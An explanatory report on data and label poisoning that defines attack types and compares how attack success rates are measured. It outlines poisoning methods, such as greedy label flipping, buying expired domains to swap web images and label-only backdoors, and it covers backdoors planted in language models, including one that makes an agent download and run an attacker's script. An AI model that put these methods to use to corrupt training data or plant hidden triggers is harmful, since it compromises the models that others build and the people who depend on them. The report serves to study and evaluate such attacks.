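# Attack success rates in data poisoning and label poisoning: how they are defined and compared

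## What is data poisoning, and how does label poisoning differ from it?

Data poisoning is tampering with the data a machine-learning model learns from to change what the trained model does. Label poisoning is a narrower case in which the attacker changes only the labels, the answers attached to the training examples. Researchers usually measure these attacks by their attack success rate (ASR), the share of trials in which the attacker's stated goal is achieved. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (AI 100-2e2025), the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces data poisoning to a 2006 attack on software that wrote signatures for computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned models for images, text, malware and medical records.

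### One training image, four ways to tamper with it

A classifier learns from examples that each pair an input, such as a photograph, with a label naming its class. Training adjusts the model's parameters to minimise how often its predictions disagree with the labels, a principle called empirical risk minimisation. The simplest theory assumes that the examples are uncorrupted, but Diochnos (2026) notes in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that real examples rarely are. Training does not check whether labels are correct, so if a picture of a truck is labelled "deer", it pushes the model towards answering "deer" for that truck.

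CIFAR-10, a small image dataset that many poisoning papers use, makes the division between input and label easy to see. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes. In the binary version that Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes, every image takes up 3,073 bytes: one byte for the label, a number from 0 to 9, and 3,072 bytes for the pixels. Truck is 9 and deer is 4. An attacker who can write to one truck's record has these options:

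| What the attacker does | With the truck picture | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the label only | Leaves all 3,072 pixel values alone and writes 4 in place of 9 | Label poisoning |
| Changes the input only | Keeps the label "truck" and nudges the pixels until the network's internal features for the picture resemble those of one particular deer | Input-altering attack (also clean-label, if people still see a truck) |
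| Changes both | Stamps a small patch in the corner and writes "deer" | Input-altering attack |
| Adds an example | Slips in a 50,001st picture with a label of the attacker's choosing | Input-altering attack |

Relabelled trucks make the network worse at telling trucks from deer. The nudged truck trains the network to classify that one deer as a truck. Enough patched trucks train the network to classify images with the patch as deer. NIST credits this method to a 2017 attack called BadNets.

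Adding new, wrongly labelled examples is a borderline case. NIST's account of label flipping includes it, and many papers would call it label poisoning. But the attacker has to supply new inputs, which someone with access only to the labels cannot do. In this report, label poisoning therefore means changing only the labels, without altering or adding inputs.

### A part of data poisoning, whatever some papers call it

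Under these definitions, label poisoning is one kind of data poisoning. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) explicitly describes it as a special case. NIST defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples, which is broad enough to include label poisoning.

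Other papers use these terms less consistently. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides data poisoning into label attacks, input attacks and "data attacks", which change both the input and the label or fabricate the whole example, so "data" refers both to the whole field and to one category within it. The survey also uses *input attack* and *clean-label attack* as synonyms. The threat model in *FedNIA* (2025), a defence for models that many parties train together, lists sample poisoning, label flipping and backdoors as three separate categories.

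That list mixes what the attacker changes with what the attacker wants. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) does the same when it compares "label flipping" with "backdoor poisoning". It concludes that flipping shows up in ordinary accuracy figures while the backdoor stays covert. This may well be true of the attacks in that experiment, but it is not true of label changes in general, because Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, built a backdoor by changing only labels, a method they named FLIP. A gap between "label flipping" and "backdoor" results can therefore come from the attacker's goal, the kind of tampering, or both, and readers cannot tell which from the names alone.

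Below, *data poisoning* always includes label poisoning. An *input-altering attack* is any attack that changes or adds inputs, whether or not it also changes labels.

### Clean-label attacks and honest mistakes

In label poisoning, the attacker changes only the labels, whereas in a clean-label attack the attacker changes the inputs. Every poisoned example in a clean-label attack keeps a label that looks correct to a person.

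Researchers disagree about which of the two is harder to detect. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned training sets, describes clean-label attacks as stealthier because they survive inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) agrees, and uses "dirty-label" for attacks that manipulate labels. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) instead argue in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* that label poisoning is particularly hard to detect because the input data stay unchanged. The two sides seem to assume different kinds of inspection. A person who sees a truck labeled "deer" will notice the error immediately, but only if they look at that picture among 50,000. Software that scans images for strange patches will miss the error because the image itself is unaltered.

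Wrong labels also occur without an attack, which makes the person's job harder still. Diochnos lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and failing sensors as causes. In the experiment behind *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), three crowd workers independently labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. Any single set of these labels was wrong for 17 to 18% of the images, and a majority vote among the three still left 9.03% wrong. All three agreed on only 60.27% of the images. In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), Dey and Islam study an attacker who changes 1,500 labels in the same dataset, or 3%, which is about a sixth of the number wrong in a single set of the crowd workers' labels.

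What separates poisoning from noise, then, is that somebody chooses the errors. Their number can be quite small. A little algebra shows why the choice matters. Take two classes, and suppose that chance flips each label with probability $\eta$, below one half. A classifier whose true error rate is $e$ will disagree with the noisy labels at the rate

$$e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e .$$

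With $\eta = 0.18$, a classifier that errs 5% of the time disagrees with 21.2% of the labels, and one that errs 20% of the time disagrees with 30.8%, so the better classifier still looks better. Diochnos explains that learning survives random noise, given enough data, because the noise preserves the expected ordering of the candidate classifiers. (Human mistakes are less even than this, since people presumably confuse cats with dogs more often than trucks with deer.) An attacker can instead choose flips that reverse the ordering. In an example from Diochnos, a fairly modest budget of corrupted labels makes the same learning rule produce a catastrophically bad classifier.

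Bal and colleagues call deep networks inherently vulnerable to random noise, while Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, call them extremely resilient to it. The amount of noise probably explains most of the disagreement. A network can still learn from the correct labels when they are the majority, but it has nothing to learn from completely random ones. Both groups agree that adversarial errors are more dangerous than random ones.

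### Who controls the labels, and who controls the inputs

An attacker who can change labels and nothing else may sound contrived. Jha and colleagues give two situations in which the restriction is natural.

Crowd-sourced annotation is the simpler of the two cases. ImageNet, a standard vision dataset, contains more than 14 million images that workers labelled by hand through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace open to almost anyone. Workers choose a class for each image but cannot change the image itself, so they could poison the labels even if the dataset owner took every photograph. Because honest workers make many mistakes, a group of colluding workers could mislabel chosen images without standing out. Bal and colleagues raise the same concern about the human-annotated labels used to train large language models.

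The other situation is knowledge distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. The developer collects clean images, runs them through a teacher that somebody else has shared, and uses its predictions as labels, so anyone who has tampered with the teacher controls the labels. This attacker has finer control than a crowd worker, who must name one class, because the teacher can assign a probability to each of the ten classes. Distillation once had a reputation as a defence. When Jha and colleagues distilled a teacher with a conventional backdoor, the attack worked on 99.8% of test images for the teacher but on only 0.2% for the student. However, labels they designed for the purpose did implant a backdoor in the student.

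People who publish on the web, by contrast, can change the data but not the labels. Some very large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user has to download the images from those addresses. Carlini and colleagues pointed out that some of the domains have expired, and that anyone who buys one can serve any image from the old address. They calculated that in 2023 it would have cost $60 to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The buyer can't change the captions, which are stored in the published list, but can choose domains whose captions suit the attack. After the researchers warned the maintainers of ten vulnerable datasets, six adopted integrity checks, which let downloaders detect a swapped image. NIST gives a similar example from security, in which malware writers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus signatures supply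 the labels.

The term "clean-label" has two senses. NIST calls an attack clean-label if the attacker does not control the labels, so everything the domain buyer does is clean-label. But the buyer can replace the picture captioned "red truck" with one of a deer, and the dataset then labels a deer as a truck. A dishonest crowd worker could produce the same example by mislabelling a photograph of a deer. Papers that craft clean-label attacks on images mostly use the term more strictly, to mean that the poisoned example still looks correctly labelled, and this report uses that stricter sense below.

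Some attackers control both the inputs and the labels. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) note that a malicious participant in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model on data that never leaves them, has complete control over the inputs and labels on their own device. The same is true of someone who writes text that a language model is trained on, because a model that learns to predict the next word takes its inputs and labels from the same passage. Carlini and colleagues showed that someone could edit Wikipedia just before a scheduled snapshot, so that the snapshot would contain the edit even if Wikipedia was later corrected.

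### What the attacker wants

An *availability attack*, also called an indiscriminate attack, aims to make the model perform so badly overall that it is of little use. A *single-target attack* aims to make the model misclassify one chosen, unmodified test input, such as a particular photograph of a truck, while behaving normally on other inputs. A *backdoor attack* aims to make the model give the output the attacker wants when a chosen pattern or phrase, the *trigger*, appears in the input, and behave normally otherwise.

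NIST and Zhao and colleagues both recognise these three goals, with small differences. NIST's definition of targeted poisoning covers attacks on a few chosen samples and on whole subpopulations, so the single-target attack is its narrowest form. NIST also notes that targeted poisoning is very easy for an attacker who controls the labels, because a few mislabelled samples are enough, and that researchers have therefore mostly studied it in the clean-label setting.

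The taxonomy's description of backdoors is slightly out of date. It has the attacker adding the trigger to both the poisoned training samples and the test samples, but label-only backdoors don't need the trigger in the training samples. In Dey and Islam's experiments, no training image contains the trigger, yet the attack succeeds on 99.7% of the test images that do. The attacker must still get the trigger into an input once the model is in use.

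### The attacker's problem in general form

Whatever the goal and the kind of access, the sequence of events is the same. The attacker picks the poison, the victim trains on it, and the attacker's score depends on the model that comes out. Goldblum and colleagues write this as a two-level (or bilevel) optimisation problem, one problem nested inside another. In a general notation:

$$\max_{D' \in \mathcal{B}(D)} A(\theta') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta' \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in D'} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big)$$

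Here $D$ is the unpoisoned training set and $\mathcal{B}(D)$ is the set of all datasets the attacker could turn it into. The inner problem, on the right, is the victim's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta'$ that give the model $f$ the smallest total loss $\ell$ (a penalty for wrong predictions) on the poisoned set $D'$. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the dataset whose trained model gets the highest value of $A$, the attacker's own measure of success.

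In this formula, the attacker's access and budget determine $\mathcal{B}(D)$. For label poisoning with a budget of 1,500 on CIFAR-10, $\mathcal{B}(D)$ contains every dataset with the same 50,000 images and at most 1,500 altered labels. For a clean-label attack, it contains datasets with the same labels and slight changes to some pixel values. The attacker's goal determines $A$, which could be the model's error on a whole test set, its prediction for one image, or its predictions for images with a trigger.

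Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is infeasible even for small training sets. In 2018, Paudice and colleagues flipped up to 20 labels in training sets of 100 points. There are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 20 points out of 100, and each would need its own training run, so they used a greedy search instead. In each round, they flipped one label, retrained the model, recorded its error on separate data, and undid the flip. After trying every remaining label this way, they kept the flip that raised the error most. Twenty rounds take 1,810 training runs. The result need not be optimal, but it multiplied the error of a simple linear classifier by between 2.8 and 6.0 on three small datasets. Bal and colleagues have since shown that RoBERTa, a far larger language model, also loses accuracy on a sentiment task when an attacker flips the labels of the most influential training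 examples, and loses more as the attacker flips more labels.

For a network trained on 50,000 images, one greedy pass would take 50,000 training runs, so attackers at that scale rely on approximations that need less computation. They often do not know which architecture or settings the victim will use, so they also have to guess at the inner problem and plan the attack on a stand-in model. $A$ is still measured on the victim's model.

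## What counts as success for each attacker goal?

For an availability attack, researchers measure $A$ by how much the model's error on ordinary test inputs rises. For a single-target attack, they report the share of training runs after which the chosen input gets the label the attacker wanted. For a backdoor attack, they add the trigger to many test inputs and report the share that the model puts in the attacker's class. Both shares are called the attack success rate, though the first is taken over training runs and the second over test inputs.

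### Availability attacks: the rise in test error

A model's test error is the proportion of test examples it gets wrong. To measure an availability attack, researchers compare two such errors:

$$\mathrm{err}(\theta)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(x)\neq y\big],\qquad \text{rise}=\mathrm{err}(\theta')-\mathrm{err}(\theta_0)$$

Here $S$ is a set of test inputs $x$ with their correct labels $y$, $|S|$ is the number of examples in $S$, and $f_\theta(x)$ is the label that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives to $x$. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The poisoned model's parameters are again $\theta'$, and $\theta_0$ are the parameters that the same training produces from unpoisoned data. Every wrong label counts equally towards the error, whether the model labels a truck as a deer or as a frog.

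Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) used this error in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. When they added 3% poisoned data to a spam-filtering dataset, the test error of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24%. On a dataset of film reviews, it rose from 12% to 29%. These increases are similar in percentage points (21 and 17), but the spam filter's error rose to 8 times its original level and the review classifier's to 2.4 times. Paudice and colleagues' results, with errors 2.8 to 6.0 times as high as before, are also multiples, and converting them to percentage points requires the original errors. Koh and colleagues also let their attacker see the test set in advance, a deliberately generous assumption for a defender who wants to be safe against the worst case.

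An availability attack has no natural yes-or-no criterion for success. A study could count an attack as successful once accuracy falls below some level, but the resulting success rate would depend heavily on the level chosen, so the drop in accuracy is more informative. Small differences between drops still need careful interpretation. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, random label flips lowered the accuracy of a linear classifier of clothing pictures by 5.2 points at a poisoning rate of 5%, 6.6 points at 10% and 6.0 points at 20%. The smaller drop at 20% than at 10% may well be chance, because the test set had only 2,000 images, which leaves each accuracy uncertain by about a point, and the experiments used one fixed random seed throughout.

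### Single-target attacks: one input per training run

For a single-target attack the formula is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{single}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta'_i}(x_i)=y^{*}_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of attack runs. In run $i$ the attacker picks a test input $x_i$ and a wrong label $y^{*}_i$ and poisons the training set. The victim trains on it and ends up with parameters $\theta'_i$. The run then contributes a single 1 or 0.

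Under this formula, an attack succeeds only if the model predicts one specific label. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* that this is stricter than counting any misclassification. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) apply the same rule in *Witches' Brew*, using the example of an attacker who wants a luggage scanner to classify one particular bag as safe. If the scanner mistakes the bag's contents for some other dangerous object, its answer is wrong but the attacker has gained nothing. With only two classes, the distinction disappears because there is only one wrong label.

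"Gets the label" can also mean only that the attacker's label is among the model's top few answers. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned dataset to Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trains a model without showing the customer how. In five runs against one target image, the attacker's label was among the model's five most likely answers every time but ranked first only once. The success rate is therefore 20% under the formula above and 100% if a place in the top five counts.

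Another choice is whether to count an attack as successful when the unpoisoned model already gets the input wrong. Xu and colleagues planned 9,000 pairs of a target image and an attacker's label. For one of their analyses, they removed 1,135 pairs because the unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's label.

### Backdoor attacks: many inputs, one model

A backdoor study usually trains a model, adds the trigger to a large number of test inputs, and calculates

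$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}\mathbf{1}\big[f_{\theta'}(\tau(x))=y^{*}\big],\qquad \text{clean accuracy}=1-\mathrm{err}(\theta')$$

where $\tau(x)$ is the input $x$ with the trigger added, $y^{*}$ is the attacker's target class, and $E$ is the set of test examples that the researchers consider eligible. The formula looks much the same from paper to paper. The set $E$ does not.

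Most definitions leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, as a deer that stays a deer proves nothing about the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) and *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) both do this. An early definition, in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), is simply the percentage of triggered inputs classified as the target label, and it mentions no such exclusion. If $\pi$ is the share of test inputs in the target class, and $r$ is the share of those that keep their label when the trigger appears, then

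$$\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{all}}=(1-\pi)\,\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{others}}+\pi r .$$

A trigger that has no effect on an accurate model still scores nearly 10% this way when there are ten equally sized classes, and nearly 50% when there are two, such as positive and negative reviews.

The 2017 paper made its measure stricter in a different way. It counted a prediction only if the model gave it a probability above 0.85, because face-recognition systems often reject uncertain matches. It dropped this threshold for triggers made with the wrong key. Successes with those triggers counted against the attack, so both choices made its results look worse.

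Some studies draw $E$ from a single source class. Jha and colleagues put the trigger only on truck images in their main experiments, and their attack became weaker when they put the trigger on images from every class except the target. *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (2024) also uses one source class per trial, but it calls this the "target" class and calls the attacker's preferred answer the "intended" label. Other backdoor papers usually use "target class" to mean the attacker's preferred answer, so anyone comparing rates has to check which meaning each paper uses.

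*Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (Corallo, Conti and colleagues, 2026) is even more selective. It keeps only inputs that the backdoored model classifies correctly without the trigger, to exclude errors unrelated to the backdoor. It also defines an untargeted version, in which any change from a right answer to a wrong one is a success. For a driving model that outputs four yes-or-no actions, an answer counts as correct, or as the attacker's target, only if all four match.

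### The same model under five denominators and rules

An example with invented counts shows how much these choices can matter. Suppose a backdoored model has a test set of 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's target class is deer. The (invented) results are:

| Test images | Number | Labelled "deer" with the trigger |
|---|---:|---:|
| Deer | 1,000 | 990 |
| Other classes, classified correctly without the trigger | 8,100 | 3,780 |
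| Other classes, classified wrongly without the trigger | 900 | 720 |

Suppose also that the 9,000 images from other classes include 1,000 trucks, of which 900 become "deer", and that the trigger turns a further 810 of the 8,100 correctly classified images into something that is wrong but not a deer. One model then has all of these success rates:

| What counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
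| All images, answer must be "deer" | 5,490 / 10,000 | 54.9% |
| All images except deer | 4,500 / 9,000 | 50.0% |
| Non-deer that the model gets right without the trigger | 3,780 / 8,100 | 46.7% |
| The same 8,100 images, any wrong answer | 4,590 / 8,100 | 56.7% |
| Trucks only | 900 / 1,000 | 90.0% |

A reader could mistake the gap between 50.0% and 46.7% for a small improvement in a defence, or the gap between 50% and 90% for the difference between a mediocre attack and an excellent one. The choice of denominator matters most when success rates are middling. It hardly matters for an attack that works on nearly everything, because all five figures then approach 100%.

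Leaving out the target class seems clearly right, because those inputs already belong to the class the attack is aiming for. The case for leaving out misclassified inputs is weaker. Doing so removes images that the model would have classified as "deer" anyway, but Corallo and colleagues use the backdoored model to decide which inputs are eligible, and poisoning can change which inputs that model classifies correctly. Two attacks on the same test set may therefore have different denominators. Filtering with the unpoisoned model would keep the set fixed, but it would require training one more model.

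### How precise is a rate from 100 runs?

In a single-target study, each trial is a whole training run on poisoned data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) compared existing attacks on a common benchmark. For each trial, the researchers picked one of ten pre-trained networks, randomly drew a target image and the images to alter, made the poison, retrained the network, and checked its prediction for the target. The feature collision attack, which works like the nudged truck picture described earlier, succeeded in 92 of 100 trials when they recreated its original setting.

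Another hundred trials would probably give a slightly different number. The standard error estimates the typical size of that chance variation. For an observed success rate $\hat p$ in $N$ independent trials it is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/N}$, so

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{100}}\approx 0.027,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.92\times 0.08}{30}}\approx 0.050 .$$

The same rate is thus uncertain by 2.7 points after 100 runs and by about 5 points after 30. The original feature-collision experiments used 30 trials each. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, experiments with a rival method, convex polytope, used 50, and the original paper on a hidden-trigger backdoor attack showed only ten for CIFAR-10.

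A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the measured rate. For a rate of 92%, that is roughly 87 to 97% with 100 runs and 82 to 102% with 30 runs. The upper limit of 102% is impossible, and arises because the formula works badly when there are very few failures. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, gives about 77 to 98% for the 30 runs. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a cruder fix, putting $\hat p=1/2$ into the formula whenever they saw fewer than five successes or fewer than five failures. This gives the largest possible standard error, which is why their tables contain entries such as 100% ± 5.

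Rankings are less certain than single rates because the errors of both attacks affect the comparison. In the recreated original settings, feature collision scored 92%, convex polytope 88%, a clean-label backdoor 86% and the hidden-trigger backdoor 69%. The difference between 92% and 88% is smaller than its standard error, which is about 4.2 points if the trials are independent. Only the hidden-trigger attack is clearly behind. The settings also differed between attacks, so even a clear gap would not show which method is better. Both backdoor figures come from trials with one patched image each, so they are not comparable with backdoor rates measured elsewhere on thousands of images.

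The formula also assumes that runs are independent, which is often not true. Geiping and colleagues made poison for ten target cases and trained eight new victim models on each, for a total of 80 runs. For a small network they reported a success rate of 86.25% with a standard error of 9.43 points. If the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been 3.9 points, so the 80 runs carried about as much information as 13 independent ones. This is presumably because targets vary in difficulty, and retraining on an easy target mostly repeats the same success.

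Xu and colleagues' data show the clustering. They attacked 100 pictures of planes, aiming at each of the nine other labels in turn, with eight training runs per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%. If every run had had that same chance of success, about 15% of the 900 attacks would have succeeded in all eight runs, and just over 1% would have succeeded in three or fewer. Instead, 58.67% succeeded in all eight, and 17.44% succeeded in three or fewer. For estimating the average rate with a fixed amount of computing time, new targets are therefore more useful than more runs on the old ones.

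A perfect score warrants the same caution. Geiping and colleagues report 100% success with a standard error of zero in one setting, but an attack that works on only three quarters of all targets would still succeed on every target in about one in 18 tests of ten targets.

### Thousands of test images, one training run

If 92% of 9,000 triggered images go to the target class, the same formula gives the backdoor rate a far smaller standard error, 0.3 points. Because all 9,000 predictions come from one trained model, this standard error measures only the uncertainty in that model's rate on similar images. It gives almost no information about what would happen if the victim trained again with the same poison.

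Attack success can vary between training runs because the network starts from random parameters and is trained on the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In one of Corallo and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary neural network had to multiply a handwritten digit by a second number, and a patch on the image was supposed to make it output 13. Over five seeds, the mean success rate was 59.9%, with a standard deviation of 48.9 percentage points. Three runs near 100% and two near zero would give almost exactly these figures. If that is what happened, no run was close to 60%, and a study with one seed would have reported a success rate near either 100% or zero.

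Other backdoors give much steadier results. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026) retrained CIFAR-10 models with five seeds at a poisoning rate of 5%. For three well-known attacks, including BadNets, both the success rate and the clean accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. A high poisoning rate does not guarantee this stability, though, since Corallo and colleagues' results varied even with 10% of the data poisoned. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (2026) studies models that several parties train together, using different features of the same examples. It describes attacks that succeed under one seed and fail under another. It also found that success swung from one pass through the training data to the next, so an attack on these models can look good simply because of when training stopped.

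Defences may also add variation. *SoK* (2025), a study of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, repeated a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100 at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. Clean accuracy stayed stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. The study recommends repeating runs and reporting a measure of spread. When runs either work or fail, as they seem to have done for Corallo and colleagues, listing the individual results would be better still, because a mean and standard deviation make readers picture results clustered around the mean.

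### Clean accuracy and the rest of the curve

A model that answers "deer" to every image has a backdoor success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy on ten equal classes is 10%, so nobody would deploy it. A backdoor success rate alone therefore does not show that the attack met its goal, which includes normal behaviour when the trigger is absent. Restricting the denominator to correctly classified inputs does not solve the problem. It would leave the always-deer model with no eligible inputs, but a model that classified only 100 non-deer images correctly, and changed all 100 to "deer" when the trigger appeared, would still score 100%.

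Clean accuracy needs to be compared with the unpoisoned model's accuracy to show how much the attack reduced it. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, one backdoored classifier of handwritten digits had a clean accuracy of 83.3%, only 0.7 points below the unpoisoned version's 84.0%. Across all the paper's backdoor experiments, success rates ranged from 96.7 to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 points, and in three cases it rose slightly.

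An attacker can usually raise the success rate by adding more poison, but this lowers clean accuracy. Jha and colleagues therefore define an attack's strength by the whole curve of success rate against clean accuracy. The figures below come from their label-only backdoor on CIFAR-10, for three triggers: a faint wave pattern across the image, small patches in the corners, and three altered pixels. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then the success rate on truck images containing the trigger, in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

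| Labels changed | Wave pattern | Corner patches | Three pixels |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 92.4 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 92.6 / 0.0 |
| 150 | 92.3 / 12.4 | 92.4 / 28.4 | 92.2 / 3.3 |
| 300 | 92.1 / 54.9 | 92.0 / 95.3 | 91.7 / 6.0 |
| 500 | 91.7 / 87.2 | 91.6 / 99.6 | 91.2 / 10.8 |
| 1,000 | 90.7 / 99.4 | 90.8 / 99.5 | 90.0 / 21.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.9 / 99.8 | 89.9 / 99.9 | 88.9 / 29.9 |

The wave pattern and the corner patches have similar success rates at 1,500 poisoned labels, but at 300 their rates differ by 40 points, with almost the same clean accuracy. The table also shows that adding more poisoned labels eventually raises success very little. For the wave pattern, going from 300 to 500 labels raises success by 32 points and lowers clean accuracy by about 0.4 points, whereas going from 1,000 to 1,500 raises success by only 0.4 points and lowers accuracy by about 0.8.

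If one attack has a higher success rate than another at every level of clean accuracy, it is the stronger attack. If their curves of success rate against clean accuracy cross, which attack is stronger depends on how much the attacker cares about staying unnoticed. Jha and colleagues define the attacker's objective as the success rate plus $\lambda$ times the clean accuracy, where the attacker has to choose the weight $\lambda$.

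In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) also recommend plotting success and clean performance against the poisoning budget, and note that extra poison often brings diminishing returns after some point. (Their general formula also allows partial successes between 0 and 1, which matters mostly for generated text.) The curve can be steep. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tested an attack on LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that adapt a language model to a task. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples, the same as with none, and every time with 25. Clean accuracy was about 96% in both cases.

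Testing only 10 examples would have made the model look resistant, and testing only 50 would have hidden how few the attacker needs. The sweep locates the jump only roughly, because it used one seed and tested nothing between 10 and 25 examples. Additional seeds would be most useful near the jump if, as seems likely, chance in training matters most there.

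## How is success measured when the model writes text?

Success rates for image classifiers measure how often the model's label is the one the attacker wanted. A language model writes a string of tokens (words or parts of words) instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels, and a huge number of strings could satisfy the same attacker. If the attacker wants the model to insult people, checking its output against one particular insult would count nearly every success as a failure. Each study therefore has to choose its own test for whether the attack worked.

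Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers on poisoning language models, write this test as a function $F$. It takes the correct answer $y$ and the model's output, and returns 1 for a success, 0 for a failure, or something in between. The backdoor formula then becomes

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(x,y)\in E}F\big(y,\,f_{\theta'}(\tau(x))\big).$$

For a classifier, $F$ checks whether the output equals the target class. For text, recent studies have based $F$ on how surprising the output is, what language it is in, whether it contains a certain string, or how another language model evaluates it.

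### Gibberish and German

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted backdoors during pretraining, when a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The trigger was meant to make the model write gibberish. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to test at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text anyway.

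To detect gibberish, they used perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is to predict. For a text of $T$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model gives each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 50 means that the tokens were, on average, about as hard to predict as a choice among 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 prompts with and without the trigger, and calculated how much the trigger raised the average perplexity.

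They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, based on a qualitative judgement that the text is noticeably degraded beyond that point. Their main result, that 250 poisoned documents are enough at every model size they tried, doesn't depend on the exact threshold, because the increases exceeded 200 by the end of training. A threshold of 100 would have given the same results for the finished models, but the backdoor would have counted as working only from a later point in training.

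An average increase in perplexity also doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. If the trigger raised perplexity by 200 on 75 of the 300 prompts and did nothing on the other 225, the average increase would be 50, although the attack failed on three quarters of the prompts. Perplexity only suits attacks whose output is meant to look strange, because fluent false statements and text that repeats one word over and over both have low perplexity.

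In a second set of experiments, Souly and colleagues trained an existing open model, Pythia, to switch from English to German after the trigger. The success rate is the percentage of outputs with the trigger in which the language changes. They argue that this test is objective, easy to interpret and largely independent of the model's capability. Harmfulness scores may depend more on capability, since a more capable model can give more useful answers to a harmful request even if its backdoor is no stronger.

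In these experiments, "clean accuracy" is the percentage of outputs without the trigger that stay in the same language, which differs from the usual meaning. A model that had begun writing bad English would still score 100%. To rule that out, they ran one backdoored model on eight standard language benchmarks, and its accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the original model's on all eight.

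### Searching for a string, or asking another model

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a more literal test. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on partly poisoned web text, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that carry out requests by writing terminal commands. The attacker wants the agent to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's address and runs it. The test searches the output for that command, allows for variations in its options, and does not count a mention of the address alone.

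A matched command might not work, so Hu and colleagues had another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check random samples of the matching outputs. It classified 98.5% of the matched commands as runnable as written for one kind of trigger and 93.7% for the other. This check can reveal overcounting but not undercounting, because it excludes outputs that failed to match, such as those containing a working command in an unexpected form. An answer that quoted the command to warn against it would also count as a success.

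Matching an answer against a list of strings cannot establish whether a model has complied with a harmful request, because both refusals and compliant answers vary too much to list. Souly and colleagues faced this problem when they fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller, more specialised dataset) the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse such requests unless the trigger was present. They asked GPT-4o to classify each answer as compliance or refusal, using a grading prompt adapted from StrongREJECT, an existing test of harmful requests.

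A judge makes mistakes, and these matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose a judge recognises a share $s$ of the true successes and wrongly counts a share $f$ of the failures as successes. If the true success rate is $p$, the measured rate will be

$$sp+f(1-p).$$

With $s=0.95$ and $f=0.05$, a true rate of 90% is measured as 86%, which is a small error, but a true rate of 2% is measured as 6.8%, more than three times the true rate. A search for an exact and unusual command produces almost no false alarms, so it can give meaningful results at rates too low for a judge with this error rate to measure.

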